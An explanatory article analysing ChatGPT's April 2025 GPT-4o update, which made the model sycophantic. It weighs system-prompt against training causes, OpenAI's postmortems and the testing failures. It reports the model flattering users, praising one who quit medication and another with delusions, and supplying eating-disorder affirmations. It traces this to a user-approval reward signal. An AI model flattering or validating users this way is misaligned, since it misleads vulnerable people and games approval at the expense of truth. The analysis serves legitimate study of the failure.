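# ChatGPT's April 2025 sycophancy rollback: a fault of training first patched by prompt

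## What happened in April 2025, and how ChatGPT's behavior is set

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In one exchange that CNN (2025) reported, a user wrote "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode.

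OpenAI tried two remedies. On the Sunday night after the release, it rewrote the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which replaces a released model with an earlier version. Rewriting the instructions doesn't change the model itself, whereas a rollback removes whatever the latest training added. The two remedies came so close together that a user who found ChatGPT tolerable again by Wednesday couldn't tell which had helped. Distinguishing a fault in a chatbot's instructions from one in its training takes some knowledge of how the product produces an answer.

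### What shapes an answer

ChatGPT's replies come from a language model, a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what should follow. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers, so everyone on the same version of GPT-4o is using the same weights.

Training has two broad stages. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge collection of documents. The base model makes a poor assistant, so post-training then turns it into something that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the postmortem of 2 May, describes this second stage. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt,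 and the training system rates them and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each source of ratings is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

The weights given to those signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In an invented example, a user submits a bad business plan and the model drafts one candid reply and one flattering reply. The accuracy signal scores them 0.8 and 0.3, and the user-approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total and accuracy for the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.42. If approval counts for three fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.56, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though no one asked for it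 and neither signal changed. OpenAI's real signals are more complicated, and it has not published their weights.

OpenAI wrote that every major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved new post-training, with many small adjustments that engineers tested separately and then combined. So the April update changed the model's weights. This doesn't show that the new weights caused the flattery, because other things also shape ChatGPT's answers.

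All of those other things reach the model as text. The system prompt comes first, and contains the developer's hidden instructions for each conversation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes system prompts as initial instructions that guide a model's general behavior and tone. A developer can rewrite them without retraining the model, and the new text applies to every conversation that starts afterwards. OpenAI still adjusts ChatGPT's manner this way. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, a later model, under the heading "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

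User memory is text of the same kind, but it differs from person to person. ChatGPT can save details from earlier conversations and supply them to the model in later ones, and users can add standing instructions, so two people who type the same question may send the model quite different text. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The April update also changed when and how GPT-4o saves memories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A chatbot also normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same weights and the same text can produce a fawning answer on one try and a sober one on the next.

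### Sycophancy, and OpenAI's rule against it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. Some researchers use a narrower definition. A paper coauthored by Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, defines it as sacrificing truthfulness for agreement (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). That definition covers a model that abandons a correct sum because the user objects, but it doesn't clearly cover the exchange about medication, where the reply contains no false statement of fact. In its postmortem, OpenAI used a broader definition that included validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, as well as flattery. Most of the replies that alarmed people in April were sycophantic in this broader sense. Such replies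 are harder to test for because testers have no answer key to mark them against.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in the version dated 11 April, two weeks before the update. The section covers both senses of the word. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. On subjective ones, such as a request for criticism, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional count of five, seven and five syllables, and OpenAI marks a warm reply as a violation because it never mentions the syllables. The Decoder had already quoted the line about the sponge from the version OpenAI released in February.

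Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed to this section the day before the rollback and told Goldman he found it concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model so far from its own goals. The model clearly missed those goals, but it is harder to tell why, because the Model Spec doesn't directly control what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI uses it when choosing rewards, and its staff use it when judging a new version, so a reply that breaks the rule could come from rewards that favored something else or from a system prompt that conflicted with the rule.

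### Two places to look for the fault

A configuration-level explanation attributes a fault to a part of ChatGPT outside the model's weights, such as the system prompt, memory, or a tool like web search. A training-level explanation attributes it to the weights and the data or rewards that produced them.

Two explanations circulated within days. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X on Monday 28 April that the problem was the system message the update had launched with (VentureBeat, 2025). Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested instead that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and no one can simply turn it off, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI's postmortem attributed the problem to training.

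The distinction matters in practice because restoring a setting can fully fix a configuration fault. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company unintentionally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of one of its models in January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. When the fault is in the weights, changing the instructions is only a prompt patch. It reduces the behavior but leaves the tendency in the model, where it may show again in a long conversation or in another product that runs the same model under different instructions.

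A simple comparison would separate a fault in the configuration from a fault in the training. A tester would keep the weights fixed, ask the same few hundred questions many times under both the old and new system prompts, and count the sycophantic answers. The tester would then keep the prompt fixed and repeat the count with the April weights and the earlier ones. The fault was in the configuration if the count changes mainly with the prompt, and in the training if it changes mainly with the weights. The flattery might also appear only when the April weights run under the launch prompt, so that changing either one removes it. In that case both were necessary, and neither can be singled out as the cause. Georgetown Law leans this way when it calls sycophancy a product of interactions among training data, context, the framing of prompts and other components.

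If a new prompt reduces the flattery, that doesn't prove the old prompt caused it. The new prompt may be restraining a model that training made sycophantic, since an instruction to be direct would probably make most models blunter, even those that don't flatter users. It is just as easy to blame training wrongly. If a company changes the weights and the prompt in the same week and the flattery stops, an outsider can't tell from the improvement what either change did alone.

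OpenAI could run the whole comparison at any time because it has every version of the weights. Outsiders had less access, though it is unclear how much less. Neowin (2025) reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers through OpenAI's API, while The Decoder wrote that the API still offered an endpoint pointing to whatever model ChatGPT was using most recently. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so if the endpoint did serve the April weights, an outsider could have tested them without ChatGPT's instructions during those few days.

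### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday 25 April, so accounts differ on which day the update began. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it on X that Friday, saying it "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI described gains in science and mathematics and said the model would steer conversations more actively toward "productive results", but it published no detailed changelog or new benchmark scores. It had released the update because of good results in A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

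Complaints reached Altman the same day. A user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). He also conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. Over the weekend, users posted more examples on X and Reddit, and well-known industry figures also complained, including Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023. When one person asked for the old personality back, Altman replied that the company would eventually need to offer "multiple options".

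On Sunday 27 April Altman posted the statement that most of the press quoted. He wrote, in the text Fortune printed, that "the last couple of" updates to GPT-4o had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that fixes would come that day and during the week. His reference to more than one update implies that the trouble predated 24 April. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) offers some support for this, as it reproduces a post of 18 April in which a user calls ChatGPT the "biggest suckup" he has ever met. If Altman was right, a flaw specific to the April launch, whether in its prompt or in its training, can explain only part of what users saw.

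Late that Sunday night OpenAI pushed the prompt patch, which by most accounts removed a line about matching the user's "vibe" and added one against empty flattery. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, which OpenAI said was to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April Altman posted that the rollback had started "last night", that free users were fully back on the earlier version, and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces his post. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirmed that everyone was on the earlier version by late Tuesday.

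Set against the comparison described above, the week looks like this:

| | Launch system prompt | Patched system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **April weights** | 24 April to late on 27 April | Late on 27 April until the rollback reached the user, on 28 or 29 April |
| **Earlier weights** | Before 24 April, if the prompt did not change with the update | After the rollback, if OpenAI kept the patch |

For roughly a day, then, ChatGPT's users had the April weights under new instructions, which is the first half of the comparison. For some hours on Tuesday there was also a rough version of the second half, because free users had the earlier weights while at least some paying users still had the April ones, presumably under the same prompt. This would have been a crude test, since free and paying users use the product differently. OpenAI had the data, but it didn't give a figure in either of its posts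 for how much the flattery fell at either step.

OpenAI published the first of those posts on Tuesday 29 April and the second, much fuller one on Friday 2 May. Together they are OpenAI's attribution account, a developer's published statement of what caused a fault and the evidence it offers. In the first post, OpenAI attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it attributed the fault to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings.

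Sources disagree about which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it was one from November 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, says it was one from late March 2025. The March version is much more likely, because it fits OpenAI's phrase "the previous GPT-4o version" and the Times reporters learned its internal label, GG. They also report that GG was one of the sycophantic versions Altman had meant by "the last couple of" updates. On that account, the earlier weights in the table were still sycophantic, though less so than the April ones, and comparing the two would understate the total sycophancy that training had added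 to GPT-4o.

### The replies that users shared

Most of what the public knows about the update's behavior comes from screenshots. Their origins vary, and news outlets republished them, often from one another.

In the shortest example, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The best source is Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

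A second business plan is better documented. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), a post by a software developer who follows language models closely, quotes at length from ChatGPT's reply to a Reddit user who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT wrote, "It's not just smart — it's genius", and complimented the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. The $30,000 that reports often say ChatGPT advised him to invest is a figure from the title of the Reddit post, and it does not appear in the passage Willison quotes. Unlike in nearly all the other examples, the user also published his prompt, so anyone could try it.

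There are two versions of the medication story. CNN's, which includes the phrase "spiritual awakening journey", came from a person on Reddit, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. The other version came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that is often critical of AI companies. Its message described stopping medication and leaving a family who had made radio signals come through the walls. The reply, which VentureBeat printed, included "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." VentureBeat presents the message as an example prompt, so the exchange is evidence of how the model could respond to signs of psychosis, but not that a person in that state received the reply.

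The eating-disorder affirmations also came from a test. A user pretending to have a disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits the exchange to Bloomberg. Unlike in the other examples, the user asked for the harmful text outright. Although the exchange reads worse than the unprompted praise, it is weaker evidence of sycophancy because a model can fail this test simply by following instructions.

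Less extreme evidence came from ordinary use. Goldman, who reports on AI for Fortune, had been asking ChatGPT for feedback on outlines, without trying to provoke flattery, and noticed it calling her material "amazing" and "a game-changer".

Together, the examples leave little doubt that the behavior occurred. They come from people with no evident connection and are similar in tone, and OpenAI confirmed the general pattern. A single screenshot is weaker evidence, since a user can crop or edit it, or leave out an earlier message telling ChatGPT to play along.

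The screenshots give almost no indication of how often the sycophancy occurred. People post the replies that shock or amuse them, not the dull ones, so a collection of screenshots can't show what share of replies were sycophantic. Even a rare kind of reply could produce many screenshots, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in a million received such a reply in a week, that would be 500 people, far more than the dozens of Reddit users whose posts The Star mentioned. The sudden rise in complaints after 25 April is better evidence than any one image that something had changed, though more people go looking for flattery once it is in the news.

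A screenshot also can't show why the model answered as it did, because it leaves out the system prompt, the saved memories, the user's standing instructions and the version of the weights. Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that one of The Verge's editors entered the text about medication and radio signals and got a more measured answer. The original poster's memory or instructions might explain the difference, and so might chance, or the prompt patch if the editor tried after Sunday night. VentureBeat dated the account's post to Monday 28 April, by which time OpenAI had already changed the system prompt. If the exchange took place that day, the patched model was still congratulating a user who described delusions, which would be evidence against the system prompt being the whole problem. If the exchange took place a day earlier, it has no bearing on the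 patch.

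## Evidence from the system prompt

Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, gave the first public explanation for the flattery, attributing it to the model's configuration. He wrote on 28 April that the company had rolled out its first fix overnight. OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", he wrote, but had "found an antidote". McLaughlin had inside knowledge that outside commentators lacked, and he was writing before OpenAI had published anything about the cause. But the lines that others later quoted from his post don't include the text of the message or indicate how far the fix had reduced the flattery.

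### The two prompts

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't publish its chatbot's system prompt. Pliny the Liberator, an X user known for getting chatbots to break their rules, posted what he presented as the prompts from before and after the fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side.

In the older text, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during a conversation: "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The model was also supposed to converse naturally and show genuine curiosity. OpenAI had replaced this passage with instructions to be both warm and honest, including "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to stay professional and represent OpenAI's values.

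The old passage could plausibly have caused the trouble, because a user who is thrilled about a bad business plan has a thrilled "vibe", and a reply that matches it will sound thrilled too. Willison introduced the older text as the prompt "that caused the sycophancy". Romero (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* that the leak revealed exactly what OpenAI had changed to bring ChatGPT back to normal, though he saw nothing deliberate in the old wording and suspected a combination of factors. Goldman reported more cautiously that the changed lines could have caused the flattery, but that the problems probably went deeper than a few words in a prompt.

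The comparison showed what OpenAI changed on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. It couldn't show whether the prompt had caused the flattery, which is what people were using it to find out. Answering that question would require comparing the launch prompt with the one ChatGPT was using before 24 April.

### An older line than it seemed

Willison changed his mind over the next few days. On 30 April, after reading OpenAI's first post, he noted that the company hadn't confirmed removing the line as part of the fix, but wrote that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe it. He later updated his 29 April post to say that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and that the prompt change was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The update also said that other observers had reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much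 longer. Willison called the prompt change a temporary fix again in a 2 May post about OpenAI's postmortem.

Willison neither quotes nor links to OpenAI's own statement about the line, and OpenAI didn't mention the line in either of its posts about the episode. A likely source is the question-and-answer session that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, held on Reddit after the first post, but the published accounts quote her on other matters. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quotes her on preset personalities, and Georgetown Law quotes her as writing that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. The second remark suggests she blamed training, but it doesn't address the prompt.

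OpenAI's denial is known only from Willison's paraphrase. He had no evident reason to invent it, since it contradicted what he had already published. But OpenAI might have meant that the line played no part, or only that it wasn't the main cause, and a paraphrase can blur that difference.

Leaked system prompts support the claim that the line was older. A copy of GPT-4o's prompt dated 27 March 2025, four weeks before the launch, already contains the sentence about matching the user's vibe. So does a copy dated 16 April of the prompt for o3 and o4-mini, two other models in ChatGPT. Leaked prompts call for some caution because a chatbot can misstate its instructions, but copies from different dates and models are unlikely to share an invented sentence word for word.

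A line that had been in the prompt since March can't by itself explain why complaints rose sharply after 24 April, but it may have contributed to the milder flattery people noticed before then. Romero described about ten days of growing complaints, followed by a steep rise after the update.

The March copy does differ slightly from the launch text. It also told the model to ask relevant questions and to continue with casual conversation where that seemed natural, and neither instruction appears in the passage OpenAI removed in April. Either OpenAI edited the passage in between or one of the copies is incomplete. Dropping those two instructions seems unlikely to have made the model more flattering. Still, if OpenAI edited this passage, it may have edited others, and McLaughlin had blamed "a system message" without singling out any part of it. Outside observers narrowed his statement down to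 one line, so the age of that line is stronger evidence against their theory than against his.

Later commentators didn't settle whether the prompt had changed at launch. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, stressed that OpenAI had released new weights and "not just the system prompt". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he wrote that the prompt had changed as well, but didn't specify whether he meant at launch or on Sunday night. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that OpenAI's own postmortem didn't make clear whether the update had included changes to the system prompt. OpenAI mentioned the system prompt in that postmortem only as part of the remedy, saying it had updated the prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The company neither repeated McLaughlin's explanation nor withdrew it, and at the end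 of July Georgetown Law was still quoting his statement without the correction.

### Why a working patch doesn't locate the cause

Even without the March copy, the success of the patch wouldn't have shown that the prompt was to blame. Some invented rates of sycophantic answers show why:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier weights** | 10% | 5% |
| **April weights** | 40% | 20% |

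Users would have seen the rate rise from 10 to 40 percent at the launch and fall to 20 percent with the patch. The whole rise came from the weights, because the old prompt was in place both before and after the launch and only the weights changed. Anyone who looked only at the fall would naturally blame the old prompt, but the new prompt halves the rate with either set of weights.

In this example, the patched model is still twice as sycophantic as the one people used before the launch. A rollback without the patch would have reduced the rate to 10 percent, and a rollback with the patch to 5 percent. A more forceful instruction might have reduced the rate for the April weights to 10 percent, and users would then have noticed nothing wrong. But under the old prompt, the April weights would still have been four times as sycophantic as the earlier ones.

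The patch's success is weak evidence about whether the prompt or the training was at fault. Imagine someone who thinks, on the Sunday evening, that the two are equally likely. They guess that an instruction against flattery has a 95 percent chance of helping if the prompt is at fault, and a 90 percent chance if the training is. When the instruction helps, Bayes' rule raises their probability for the prompt from 50 percent to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, because they expected the patch to work in either case. Finding the suspect line in a prompt from March should shift their estimate much further, toward the training, because the simplest prompt explanation requires the harmful text to have arrived with the launch.

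The Sunday patch also combined two changes: OpenAI removed the passage about matching the user and added an instruction against flattery. If the new instruction caused all of the improvement, the old passage may have been harmless. A tester could separate their effects by running the April weights with the old passage alone, the new instruction alone, both, and neither. OpenAI didn't report such a test in either of its posts.

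The patch's apparent effect would also depend on what testers counted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The new prompt named flattery, the most visible form of sycophancy. Under OpenAI's broader definition, a reply that calmly supports a decision to stop taking medication is also sycophantic, even if it contains no praise. Testers who searched for words such as "genius" and "brilliant" could record a large drop in sycophancy while this more dangerous kind of agreement continued.

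### Experiments that change only the prompt

*FIGS* (2026) measured how much a system prompt alone can change a model's behavior. It tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in multi-turn conversations with a simulated user. Each model ran under a baseline system prompt and again under a "factual" prompt, which instructed it to prioritize accuracy. The weights stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the two runs had to come from the prompt.

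The researchers used 390 of the 500 test conversations to measure sycophancy and the other 110 to check for the opposite failure, in which the assistant treats the user coldly. Sycophancy fell in all eight models under the factual prompt, and the uncertainty ranges for the two prompts didn't overlap for any model. When the researchers repeated runs with three of the models, the sycophancy rates changed by only 3 to 5 percentage points, far less than the effect of changing the prompt. The results held when they changed the program that played the user.

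Along with this improvement, the factual prompt made most of the models colder. Under the baseline prompt, seven of the eight models failed the coldness checks no more than 5.5 percent of the time. When the researchers scored all 500 conversations, such failures rose significantly under the factual prompt for every model except Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These results make the Sunday patch look even less informative about where the fault lay. An instruction to favor accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight models, which came from seven companies, even though it wasn't correcting a botched update. A similar instruction would probably have reduced sycophancy in April 2025 too, whatever the cause. The effect may not have been the same size, since these models are more than a year newer than the April version of GPT-4o and may follow system prompts more closely.

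*FIGS* tested an instruction meant to reduce sycophancy, whereas the theory about the "vibe" line was that it had increased sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) can detect changes in both directions. It placed the same user text inside differently worded instructions, including a neutral version and an anti-sycophancy version, and recorded how far each wording moved a sycophancy score from the neutral one. In one task, the model judges whether a person is in the wrong and answers only "YTA" or "NTA", Reddit shorthand for "you're the asshole" and "not the asshole". A one-word verdict leaves no room for a flattering tone, so this task measures something closer to agreement alone. Measuring the "vibe" line's effect in April this way would require the April weights, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

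A fair test also has to use the same questions before and after the patch, because sycophancy varies a great deal by subject. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Comparing replies about business plans from before the patch with replies about spirituality from after it might therefore show an increase in sycophancy, even if the patch had worked well.

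### When an old line meets new weights

In the invented figures above, the new prompt halves the rate for both sets of weights. A real prompt may affect them less evenly, because developers fit prompts to a particular model. Lambert quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who says developers write tests for the behavior they want and then look for a system prompt that passes them. A line that passed with one version of a model may fail with the next.

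A second set of invented figures illustrates the harder case:

| | With the "vibe" line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier weights** | 10% | 8% |
| **April weights** | 40% | 10% |

The line adds only 2 percentage points with the earlier weights but 30 with the April weights. Without the line, the April weights look almost harmless, raising the rate only from 8 to 10 percent.

With the earlier weights, the instruction to match the user's tone might have affected only style, so that a casual message got a casual reply that still gave a candid assessment. After training that gave more weight to users' approval, the same instruction might have affected the assessment too.

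If something like this happened, McLaughlin's statement and the later denial were both partly right, because the launch prompt had unintended effects on the new model, but the suspect line had been in use for weeks without causing the same trouble. The March copy rules out the simplest prompt explanation, that OpenAI caused the trouble by adding the "vibe" line at launch. An old instruction could still have become harmful when the weights changed. Even then, the weights changed at launch and the instruction didn't, so a developer investigating why the trouble started that week would have to look at the training.

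Some evidence suggests that the same text can affect different weights differently. The factual prompt in *FIGS* made seven models significantly colder but had no clear effect on Kimi K3. ChatGPT's later habit of mentioning goblins appeared mostly under one personality setting, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*. These cases make it harder to dismiss the possibility that the "vibe" line worked this way in April, though neither shows that it did.

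### What the public record covers

The public record contains no sycophancy rates for any of the four combinations of weights and prompt, and the anecdotes are spread very unevenly across them. The screenshots from the first weekend come from the April weights under the launch prompt. There are only a few exchanges for the April weights under the patched prompt, such as the one about medication and radio signals, and their dates are uncertain.

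The March copy of the system prompt makes it likely that the earlier weights ran under much the same instructions before the launch. Scattered complaints from mid-April show that this combination also produced some flattery.

The earlier weights with the patched prompt are the least certain combination, because it isn't clear that OpenAI kept the patch after the rollback. Goldman described the patched prompt as the one "following the rollback". But Willison had posted it by 2:31 a.m. on 29 April, while the rollback was still under way, so his post doesn't show that OpenAI kept it afterwards. OpenAI may also have edited the prompt again, since it promised in its first post to refine its training techniques and system prompts.

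The most useful comparison available is therefore between the days before the launch and the days after it. The weights changed, the suspect line stayed in the prompt, and complaints rose sharply. This suggests that the new weights caused the problem, alone or in combination with the old line, unless OpenAI added another harmful instruction to the prompt at the same time. OpenAI could rule that out by publishing the prompts from before and after the launch.

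## OpenAI's two published explanations

OpenAI blamed training in both of its posts about the April update. The 29 April post is short and general, while the 2 May post is several times longer and describes how the company trains, tests and releases new versions of GPT-4o.

### From "short-term feedback" to a reward signal

In the April post, OpenAI wrote that it had been trying to make GPT-4o's default personality more intuitive and effective. It normally teaches its models to apply the principles in its Model Spec, partly by using signals from users such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this update, OpenAI said, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, GPT-4o had drifted toward answers that were supportive but insincere.

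OpenAI didn't define short-term feedback, but a thumbs-up is an obvious example, since it records how a reply felt when the user read it. A user may click it the evening ChatGPT calls his business plan brilliant, but nobody asks him to rate the reply again if he loses his savings on the plan a year later.

The April post did not make clear what OpenAI had done. It might have added a new source of feedback to training, given an existing source more weight, or trained the model as usual and then relied too heavily on user reactions when deciding whether to release it. Only the first two would explain how training made the model more sycophantic.

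The May post was much more specific. OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the new signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

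If the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something in GPT-4o's training was already encouraging it before April. On this account, the update made an existing tendency worse rather than creating a wholly new one, which fits users' complaints about milder flattery earlier in the month. OpenAI didn't say what in the training had encouraged sycophancy, or what the primary signal measures.

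The two posts are compatible on the main point but differ about the thumbs data. In April, OpenAI described learning from this data as ordinary practice, but in May it called the data an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using it this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the clicks less directly, for example to choose which answers the model should imitate. OpenAI's August 2024 release notes mentioned "experimenting with new research methods based on user feedback", but this is too vague to show whether it had.

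OpenAI didn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward either. Lambert thinks it trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to predict whether users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. A click applies to a single answer, so OpenAI would have needed a different kind of reward model, which Lambert considers unusual but feasible.

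### How sure OpenAI was

OpenAI stated as fact that the update had introduced the new reward signal, but it was tentative about the effects of its changes. It called its view of the cause an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It "believed" that the changes had weakened the primary signal, and it thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the result.

Others dropped this caution when they summarized the post. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) stated that OpenAI had botched the reward signals that kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had given more weight to user satisfaction, although OpenAI had disclosed a new signal but no weights.

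The caution made sense a week after the release, but OpenAI didn't give a firmer explanation that August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, describes the rollback and the prompt change without repeating the company's account of the cause.

The hardest part of the May explanation to check is the claim about combination. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the trouble may have come from putting them together. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that, before the update, training scored a candid reply 9 points above a flattering one. The table shows how many points each change might then have added to the flattering reply:

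| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs signal** | 5 | 10 |
| **Memory changes** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Fresher data** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 11 | 11 |

The flattering reply ends up 2 points ahead in both cases, so training would favor it equally. In case A, all three changes are needed to overturn the candid reply's lead, though the thumbs signal contributes the most. In case B, the thumbs signal is enough by itself and the other two changes hardly matter.

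To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to run an ablation, retraining the model several times with one change left out each time and measuring sycophancy in every version. Talking to the finished model wouldn't be enough. OpenAI didn't report an ablation in either post, though it may already have had some of the material, because it tests adjustments independently before combining them. If it had kept a version trained with only the thumbs signal added, a sycophancy test on that version would have distinguished case A from case B.

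OpenAI's release history is weak evidence that the thumbs signal mattered most. According to the release notes, OpenAI had already given GPT-4o newer training data in January 2025, moving the cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, and had improved how it updated memory in September 2024. The notes list no reversal of either update, whereas the thumbs signal was apparently new. But the earlier data and memory changes surely differed in detail from April's, and a change that was harmless in one update might not be in another.

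OpenAI's claim about user memory was weaker, since it had seen harm only in some cases and had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory was also the only configuration-level factor OpenAI acknowledged in the two posts. Lambert took the memory claim to mean that some people's ChatGPT setup made the problem worse while most people's made no difference. He added that such effects are extremely hard to test, because OpenAI would have to invent personas that cover the whole range of normal use. Effects limited to some users don't explain why complaints rose so sharply across ChatGPT's users after 24 April.

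### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI explained its testing more fully than the cause. Before a release, it runs the new model on offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions covering areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality. The April version generally did well on these, including those about behavior. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

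The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The typical problem in April was instead that the model agreed too readily with users who meant no harm. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

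The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had introduced a reward based on the same kind of data. If a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks earns more of them in a trial, that shows the training worked, but not that the answers got better. OpenAI's other A/B measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, could also favor a flattering model. The company didn't spell out the overlap between the reward and the test, and conceded only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

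Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well came closest to catching the fault. They tried the model by hand in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers. It released the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

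Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, wrote that the company hadn't done its homework and had ignored its expert testers. By OpenAI's account, the warning was less clear. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company considered their doubts before overruling them. Lambert found the mistake understandable. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and thought AI researchers were inclined by training and habit to trust measurements over gut feeling.

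Even if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, a poor score might not have stopped the release. The company wrote that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

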